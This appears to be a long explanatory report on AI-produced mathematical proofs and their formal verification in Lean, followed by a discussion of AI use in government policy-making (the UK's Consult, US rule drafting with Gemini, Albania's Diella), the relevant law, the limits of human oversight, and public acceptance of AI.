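OpenAI's release on October 6, 2026 bypassed the usual review. The company put the manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and called them "raw research data". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and readers had to trust the rest or check them by hand.

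OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 make up about 2% of the release, but that figure counts only the problems noticed by then. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

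At least one of the withdrawn manuscripts was on algebraic geometry, a branch of mathematics that has been especially hard to formalise. A Lean proof can use only definitions already written in Lean, and until recently few existed for this field. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports a start-up's claim that its AI agents filled much of the gap by translating the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code. If that work is sound, machines should be able to check a larger share of new results.

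Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the release, often over questions that no proof checker could have settled. Roberts reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one result, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". (The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics.) Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had.

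Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". That might mean rejecting a correct solution, but an editor can't send a paper for review if no referee can read it, and until 2026 a paper nobody could follow was usually also wrong.

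The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes its statement that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrates power, not scholarship. The association also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It is an American group with a reported 752 members and can't speak for the profession, but much more prominent mathematicians share some of its complaints. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

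Part of the anger was about credit and fair treatment. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. He later said that the October release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports his fear that researchers will avoid advanced AI tools and talk less openly about their work. If he is right, machines' skill at mathematics could increase resistance to them. A doctoral student has little reason to describe a promising idea to a chatbot if the company behind it might publish the answer first.

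OpenAI made some concessions. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and published a log of corrections, summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used. It didn't name the model or publish the prompts, although the group had recommended both. It also didn't follow the group's first recommendation, that AI companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models at all because this lets them get ahead of everyone else in the field. Sutherland also wanted it to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem the model is good at, or how many wrong proofs it wrote for each right one.

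Few of these objections imply that the theorems are false. Professionals in this case mostly object to how a company behaved, and they might object less to a different company, or to the same one if it behaved better.

### How the Riemann hypothesis passed in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers follow a regularity despite looking scattered. When Alpöge announced his proof on November 20, 2026, he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any referee could have read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

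They followed a list of four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier. The questions are meant for any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. The answers below come from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | How the checkers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the code state the right theorem? | It uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
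| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The community also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. One checker took 28 minutes. Sutherland, who repeated the process at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", whereas Hales's twelve referees were only 99% certain after four years.

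Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, as it was about to go public, and Alpöge worked there. But the people checking the proof didn't have to believe anything that he, Anthropic or Claude said about it. They did have to trust the experts who had written the statement in Mathlib and the people who had built the checking software, but these were many people with no stake in this particular proof, and anyone can inspect their work.

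Official recognition will take longer. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding its prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept the solution. The institute designed the delay to give experts time to find mistakes. The wait protects much less against error when several independent programs have already accepted a proof, though it may still give people time to work out what the proof means and who deserves credit.

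### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker doesn't verify that the theorem it has checked is the one people care about. That was easy to confirm for the Riemann hypothesis because it takes only one line to state in Mathlib.

Acceptance has been much harder for OpenAI's next claim. On October 26 the company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem; the other half is to prove that the theory has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code with an assessment of it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post on a Columbia University site, argues that the code shows only that a series of approximations has some limit, without establishing the limit's important properties.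 The official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

This is one critic's reading, and the committee's assessment was favourable enough for newspapers to report a breakthrough. But the dispute is about how well the theorem answers the question physicists asked. Running the checker again wouldn't resolve it, because both sides could agree that every line of the code is correct.

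The proof that a computer checks may also differ from the one that people read. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team examined OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem would then still be proved, but anyone who read the paper believing that a machine had verified its argument would be wrong.

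Even a perfect match wouldn't make a proof understandable. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The same article quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. Kim said the result had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which no one had yet verified.

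Kim's experience suggests that mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding why it holds. They already do this when they cite a result from a neighbouring field. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these became unconditional as soon as its proof passed, whether or not anyone had read it.

A proof alone isn't enough for people who expect it to yield new methods. In a discussion on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a year before the Riemann proof, mathematicians including Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, distinguished a finished proof from the understanding people gain by producing it. Someone who spends five years on a problem usually produces both, so journals never had to ask for the understanding separately, but a machine can supply the proof without it. One proposal was to require contributions to the literature to include both, even when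 a machine had produced the proof.

It is unclear whether this shortage of understanding will last. Alpöge hopes to simplify and explain his own argument, and the Lean community expects others to help. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the Yang–Mills proof within hours of the code's release. If these explanations are good, machines will have supplied much of what critics say is missing. But a human reader has to judge them, since an explanation is good only if somebody understands more after reading it. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg remarked at a 2023 workshop of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, that people commonly speak of artificial intelligence but not of "artificial understanding".

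People also have to judge whether a result is important. In 2020 Johan Commelin considered spending a year or more on a formal check of a theorem by Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he worried other mathematicians wouldn't care, because everyone already believed Scholze, although Scholze himself wasn't entirely sure. Commelin went ahead only after Scholze agreed to say publicly why the check mattered. With the 722 manuscripts, by contrast, many people doubted the author and some doubted the questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or ran against what experts believed. Even if Lean confirmed that a proof was correct, a journal would still have to decide whether to publish a theorem nobody had asked about.

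### Why most sciences have no equivalent check

A mathematical proof is unusually easy for a machine to check because everything relevant is in the text. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that determine how far a machine can take over a scientific task: whether the inputs are available and reliable, how much computation the task needs, how complicated the physical equipment is, and whether the goal can be defined precisely. Proof checking is well suited to automation on all four. The input is a file, one check of 17 million lines took less than half an hour, the only equipment needed is a computer, and the goal is exact.

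Suppose instead that a machine reports that a drug lowers blood pressure. A program can recalculate the averages and confirm that the statistical test was appropriate. It can't tell from the manuscript whether a nurse mislabelled the samples, whether the patients took their pills or whether the machine ran 30 analyses and reported the one that worked. The closest equivalent to rechecking the proof is repeating the trial, which costs millions of dollars and may take years. Even a successful repeat only makes the result more probable.

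A model can make accurate predictions without capturing the underlying laws. Channing and Ghosh reproduce an example in which researchers trained a model to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were highly accurate, but the forces they implied bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravity. A referee who looked only at the predicted orbits would have approved the model. Musslick and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on what the model is for. Good predictions may be enough for engineers, but basic scientists usually want to understand what they study, and a correct forecast from the wrong forces doesn't help them do that.

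Journals outside mathematics can still adopt parts of the method. They can rerun an author's code, compare the reported analysis with a plan filed in advance, and require instruments to record data in a form that nobody can edit undetected. Each of these steps reduces how much readers have to trust the author, whether human or machine. But somebody has to vouch that the data reflect the world accurately, and for now journals want that to be a person whose career would suffer if the claim were false.

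Researchers in France have also used formal verification in public administration, Mehta notes, to catch bugs in the software that calculates family benefits. Such a check can show that a program pays families what the rules prescribe, but only if someone has translated the rules correctly into code. The Riemann proof depended in a similar way on one line in Mathlib, whereas benefit rules run to many pages and lawyers disagree about what they mean.

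## How governments let machines into policy-making

Governments rely on a person to sign each new regulation and answer for it, because no program can check a regulation the way Lean checks a proof. Nobody has an exact statement of what a correct regulation would be. When a tool sorts letters or writes a first draft, a person still signs the text, so officials have been able to use machines in the early stages of policy-making without asking anyone's permission. Formally, people still make the decisions, even in Albania, whose prime minister announced in 2025 that he had put a machine in his cabinet. It is less clear how much of the machines' work the people who sign can still check.

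### Sorting what the public says

The British government asks for public comments on its plans about 500 times a year. Departments often pay consultants to read the responses, which can cost £100,000 and take months, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT has built an AI tool called Consult that finds the main themes in the responses and sorts each response under them.

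Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. AI News reported that Scottish officials also went through every response by hand. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. Their corrections to the rest hardly changed the ranking of themes, which DSIT calls the key driver of policy recommendations.

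Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. This took about two hours and cost £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool assigns themes that the experts didn't or misses themes that they did. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, a much smaller lead over the 0.74 that the groups scored against each other.

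Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total, so they presumably checked a sample. The review team also read submissions from stakeholders in detail. An ordinary customer's letter may therefore have been counted under a theme without anyone on the team reading it.

English courts expect a public body to consider consultation responses conscientiously, but a minister has never had to read them all, and summaries by officials have long been enough. Counting themes is a good way to find out what most people worry about, but it is likely to miss the one response in 50,000 from an engineer who points out that a proposed rule would make a pumping station unsafe. Officials who use Consult need some other way to look for responses like hers.

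In early September 2026 DSIT was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and wasn't taking on new ones. It planned a wider release in 2027. DSIT mentions no objections from the public or from lawyers, so the slow pace looks like ordinary testing rather than refusal. Officials have taken up general-purpose assistants more quickly. Redbox, a government tool for summarising documents and drafting briefing notes, had 5,330 users at its peak. The UK government stopped developing it after companies such as Microsoft began to offer similar tools.

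### Drafting regulations and laws

In December 2025 a presenter at the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's model Gemini could write federal regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported the plan from internal records and interviews with six employees. Attendees recalled him saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that most of the introductory text in the department's regulatory documents was "word salad". He typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like an official proposal, though one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

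The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted staff to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of a January 2026 meeting, he said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said. "We want good enough."

An American agency gives its reasons in the introductory text, and courts read it closely. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned this department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the department hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. A model could probably write several pages on that question if asked, but someone would first have to notice that the question needed an answer.

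Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". One employee thought staff would be left to proofread what the machine produced. The department also had fewer people to do the proofreading, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. But the plan may be smaller than it sounds. Zerzan presented the department as the first in a broader federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no such effort, and one official called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

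The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office would link the country's laws to court rulings and data on public services, and use AI to suggest changes to the laws. The government forecast that this would cut the time needed to make laws by up to 70%. In the American plan, officials choose the topic and the model writes the draft, whereas the Emirati system would also help decide which laws need changing. Its proposals would face fewer checks too, since the country's half-elected Federal National Council can advise on laws but can't block them.

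### Advising leaders

Advice to a leader usually leaves much less of a record for others to inspect than a draft law does. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite.

Newspapers and technology experts criticised him. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on chatbots for simple things could make him overconfident in the chatbots' abilities, and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman said that he didn't share sensitive information with chatbots.

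Critics could complain, but the prime minister did not need anyone's approval for where he got his ideas. Human advisers also influence leaders, but journalists and members of parliament know who many of those advisers are and can question them. Other politicians may have concluded from the episode that it is safer to use a chatbot without mentioning it.

Some governments have publicised their AI advisers. Romania introduced a program called Ion in March 2023 to summarise what its citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the prime minister's "live" conversation with Ion was staged and that its website stopped responding in early 2025. In June 2025 the Emirati prime minister announced that a national AI system would join his cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

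### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went furthest, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet on September 11, 2025 that included Diella, a program that appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it was now supposed to assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and rigged public contracts are a recurring complaint in the EU's reports on the country.

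A week later the government showed parliament a recorded video in which the avatar promised decisions free of favouritism. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Rama also described Diella's job much more narrowly. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, citing a February 2026 report in the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government doesn't delegate governing or final decisions to Diella. Its task was to process data and give quick answers. He still promised tenders entirely free of corruption, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decisions to the people who might be corrupt.

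So far Diella doesn't seem to have done even the narrower job. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot. That September the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the tender project was "still in development" and that the agency's staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

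#### The constitutional case

The opposition Democratic Party asked whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine of its members of parliament challenged parts of two presidential decrees in the Constitutional Court. The decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported their main argument, which was that the president had exceeded his powers because only parliament can create a body of ministerial rank.

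The court rejected the case on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons a month later. It held that the decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules, so it couldn't review them in this kind of case. It also held that the 39 members had no standing to bring a dispute about the powers of other institutions. Another reason was that Diella was never a member of the cabinet. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges described it as a platform that has no legal personality, can't act independently and serves to process procurement data faster.

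The judges also set limits for any public body that uses AI. Technology can't create, widen, transfer or replace an official's legal powers, and the official stays responsible for whatever she does with the technology. A public body must have a clear legal basis for using AI, supervise it, and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with the data.

It is uncertain how much authority these limits will have, because the court didn't rule on the substance of the complaint. One judge who agreed with the result objected that the majority had gone further than the case required. Two others dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they argued that the court should have heard the complaint in full, because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They also argued that the government couldn't excuse calling Diella a minister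 as a matter of image.

#### The corruption case

The National Agency for the Information Society, which runs the state's digital systems, developed Diella. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

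These are still allegations, and in August 2026 IntelliNews reported that the director, her deputy and two company owners faced charges but that prosecutors hadn't indicted any of them. The suspect tenders didn't include Diella's development, and El País (Uruguay) reported no sign that anyone had used the platform itself to commit irregularities.

The case still bears on whether Albanians should trust such a system. Two weeks after Rama's announcement, Kayser-Bril had warned that a program nobody could audit might make it easier to rig tenders. A corrupt official who picks the wrong bidder takes a personal risk, but someone who alters the code or the training data might favour that bidder without leaving a trace. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but that would help only if the auditors are independent of the people who run it.

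The actor Anila Bisha has sued over the use of her face for the avatar. She says she licensed her face and voice for one year for the portal's chatbot, and that nobody told her the chatbot would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million, and the government says her claim has no basis.

### What the law requires

Albania's judges relied on a principle that most legal systems share in some form. An official can't delegate a power she holds by law unless the law lets her, but she can have help in using it. Since a 1943 case, English law has let civil servants decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to parliament for what they do. A machine that drafts fits easily into this scheme, since an official adopts the text as her own.

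Letting a machine make the decision itself is legally harder. German authorities may issue a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. In Australia in 2018, a taxpayer lost a case over a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive the interest he owed. The officer who produced the letter hadn't meant to waive anything, and two of the three judges held that a decision requires somebody to have reached a conclusion in their own mind. Parliaments can avoid this problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision, as Australia's has done for several government programs.

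Governments also have to give reasons for much of what they do, and often have to hear objections first. An American agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and responds to the important ones. In principle, the reasons it gives have to be the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason for it seemed contrived. A language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision, including one that officials made for different reasons. Judges would have trouble noticing the difference. In the census case, they discovered it from internal records.

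Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The right applies to decisions about individuals, so it can cover a refused welfare claim but not the policy that sets how much all claimants get.

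The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the uses it lists as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The list includes decisions on public benefits, several uses in policing and border control, and tools that help judges research the law, but not drafting legislation. The duties were due to apply to these uses in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

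The table applies both laws as though each use took place inside the EU.

| Use of AI | Does Article 22 cover it? | Does the AI Act list it as high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting consultation responses | No | No |
| Drafting a regulation | No | No |
| Advising a prime minister | No | No |
| Scoring companies' bids for public contracts | Generally no, because it protects people and not companies | No |
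| Deciding a welfare claim | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Yes |

If Albania had been a member, neither law would have covered much of even the system that Rama first promised. A losing bidder could still have appealed under procurement law.

Another part of the AI Act does cover some policy documents. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest has to disclose that a machine wrote it. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could claim this exemption for nearly everything it publishes.

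### How much automation American law allows

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American law allows more automation than people suppose. They thought federal agencies could let machine-learning programs decide individual cases, and even choose between possible regulations, without breaking established legal principles.

One objection to letting machines into policy-making was that it would give away public power. Congress must state an "intelligible principle" when it delegates a power, and courts are especially wary of delegation to private parties, who may serve their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr replied that a program has no business interests, and that its designers have to state its goal mathematically. A mathematical goal is far more precise than many instructions courts have accepted, such as to regulate in the public interest.

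They also thought automation could satisfy the right to a fair procedure. American courts weigh what a procedure costs against how far it reduces mistakes, and an accurate program could do well on both counts. An agency could give reasons by publishing the program's goal, the kind of data it used and its test results, even if nobody could explain how it reached each answer.

When Coglianese and Lehr discussed regulations, they imagined that officials would choose the goals and specify the possible rules. A program would then simulate the rules' effects and pick the one that best met those goals. This is close to the city council that decides how many bus passengers are worth one dry home and lets a machine work out the budget.

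Their argument applies less well to chatbots. Google chose the goals for Gemini's training, and a prompt that asks for a draft regulation doesn't state mathematically what the regulation should achieve. This hardly matters if an official studies the draft and adopts it as her own judgment. But if she signs it unread, the agency can't defend itself by pointing to a precise goal that people chose.

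Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies have wide powers because they are supposed to have expertise and use it flexibly, so an agency that hands its judgment to a system it doesn't understand undermines the case for those powers. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), focused on who makes the choices built into the software. For example, if a contractor building a fraud-detection program decides how many false alarms are worth one more detected fraud, the public never gets to comment on that decision.

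These criticisms mostly concern what agencies ought to do, so they don't show that a court would stop one. Coglianese and Lehr asked what the law allows, and both sides could be right. But courts have become less deferential since 2017, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency would now find it harder to defend a model's interpretation of a statute, though the ruling matters less for the factual and technical judgments that Coglianese and Lehr mainly had in mind.

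### When human sign-off is real review

If the law mostly requires a responsible person, it matters a lot what that person does before signing. In 1936 the US Supreme Court considered an order by the secretary of agriculture that capped fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders said he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence. The court held that "the one who decides must hear," although subordinates could sift the evidence for him. But when the same dispute came back in 1941, the court said that lawyers shouldn't have questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision. So an official has a duty to consider the matter, but outsiders can seldom find out whether she did.

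In 2023 the EU's highest court considered whether Schufa, a German credit agency, was making automated decisions when it calculated scores for banks. Schufa argued that it decided nothing because the banks made the lending decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank draws heavily on it. Article 22 might therefore also cover a benefits office where a caseworker almost always follows a program's score. No similar test applies to a minister who almost always accepts a model's draft.

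People also find it hard to supervise machines well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He wanted agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

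Whether people can review a machine's work depends on the task. RAND's coauthors could check every reference in their machine-written report because a paper either exists or doesn't. A proofreader at the Department of Transportation could catch an invented court case the same way. She would have much more trouble noticing an omission, such as the option of simply requiring airbags, because no sentence in the draft would be wrong. She would need to know the subject about as well as the person who used to write the rules.

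A reviewer also needs the time and authority to reject the machine's draft. If she approves every draft, the tool may be excellent or she may have stopped reading, and her signature doesn't show which. A department could find out by slipping deliberate mistakes into some drafts, or by having a second team work on the same problem without seeing the machine's answer. Using a second team is fairly easy for a tool like Consult, where the team can sort a few hundred responses again, but having one write a whole regulation would use up much of the time the machine saved.

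Mistakes in policy are also less likely to come to light afterwards. The victims of a faulty benefits program, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, can see that their bill is wrong and complain, but nobody is told when a pipeline rule is weaker than an engineer would have made it.

Managers who want faster rules have a reason to keep review short. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department's transit agency, told a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, according to ProPublica. He predicted that humans would eventually only monitor machines dealing with other machines. If Gemini produces a draft in 20 minutes and a careful lawyer needs three weeks to review it, her review accounts for nearly all the remaining delay. If the department judges her by how quickly she clears drafts, she will probably sign them on time whether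 or not she has read them.

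## How acceptance rises and falls

An official who signs a machine's draft unread takes a political risk that depends on how much the public minds. So far, wider use of AI hasn't made people noticeably more willing to let it make decisions. Scandals over automated benefits systems led to inquiries and new rules, but governments kept automating. In the United States, opinion has shifted most clearly along party lines, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with the machines.

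### Wider use without more trust

People often come to accept a technology by using it, and Americans have taken up AI quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Rutgers found that the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. But use alone does not seem to have built trust. The share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, and the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

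Frequent users think better of AI than non-users do. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026) describes a YouGov poll in which 52% of weekly users said AI's effect on society had been positive, compared with 6% of people who never used it. This gap could exist alongside the flat trend in average confidence if the people who like AI best start using it first and nobody changes their mind as use spreads. Using AI may still improve some people's opinion of it, but if so, something else is lowering opinion by about as much.

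Young Americans are an exception to the idea that familiarity brings acceptance. They use AI more than older people do (CBS News, 2026), yet in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a majority for the first time. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, but among the young it has kept rising. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and people who use AI every day can see which parts of their jobs it does well.

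The best evidence on acceptance itself comes from Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and to another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The questions covered seven decisions, from spotting fake news and granting loans to diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. Averaged over all seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any advice from AI rose from 18% to 26%.

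The programs that score loan applications didn't get worse in those 17 months, and the survey introduced AI with examples such as driverless cars and shopping recommendations, not chatbots. People may therefore have let their impression of one kind of AI affect their view of the others. By the second survey, 45% had tried ChatGPT, and Swiss news coverage of AI had grown enormously. But comparing two surveys can't separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of reading about them, or of other changes in between.

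The change also differed by education and gender. Acceptance among university graduates stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

American opinion worsened at about the same time. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of use. Most of the change seems to have come when AI first became prominent.

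### What two benefits scandals changed

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people became less willing to rely on a model after seeing it make mistakes. Governments have reacted more slowly, even to mistakes that ruined people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job and then claim benefits. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000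 people.

The failure was in delegation, not AI, since the program did nothing more advanced than division. In 2023, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. One was to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The attorney-general's department finished consulting the public on it in January 2025, but Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department still hadn't said when a draft would appear. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced her own bill. It would make agencies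 tell people when a program has decided their case, explain the decision and let them ask for a review.

Meanwhile Australia automated more. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a program to decide how much support elderly people receive at home. Human assessors collected the information but couldn't overrule the result, even when the program put someone whose health had worsened in a lower category. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that there were 834 requests for internal review, and that the Senate had voted to let assessors overrule the program but the lower house had yet to consider the change.

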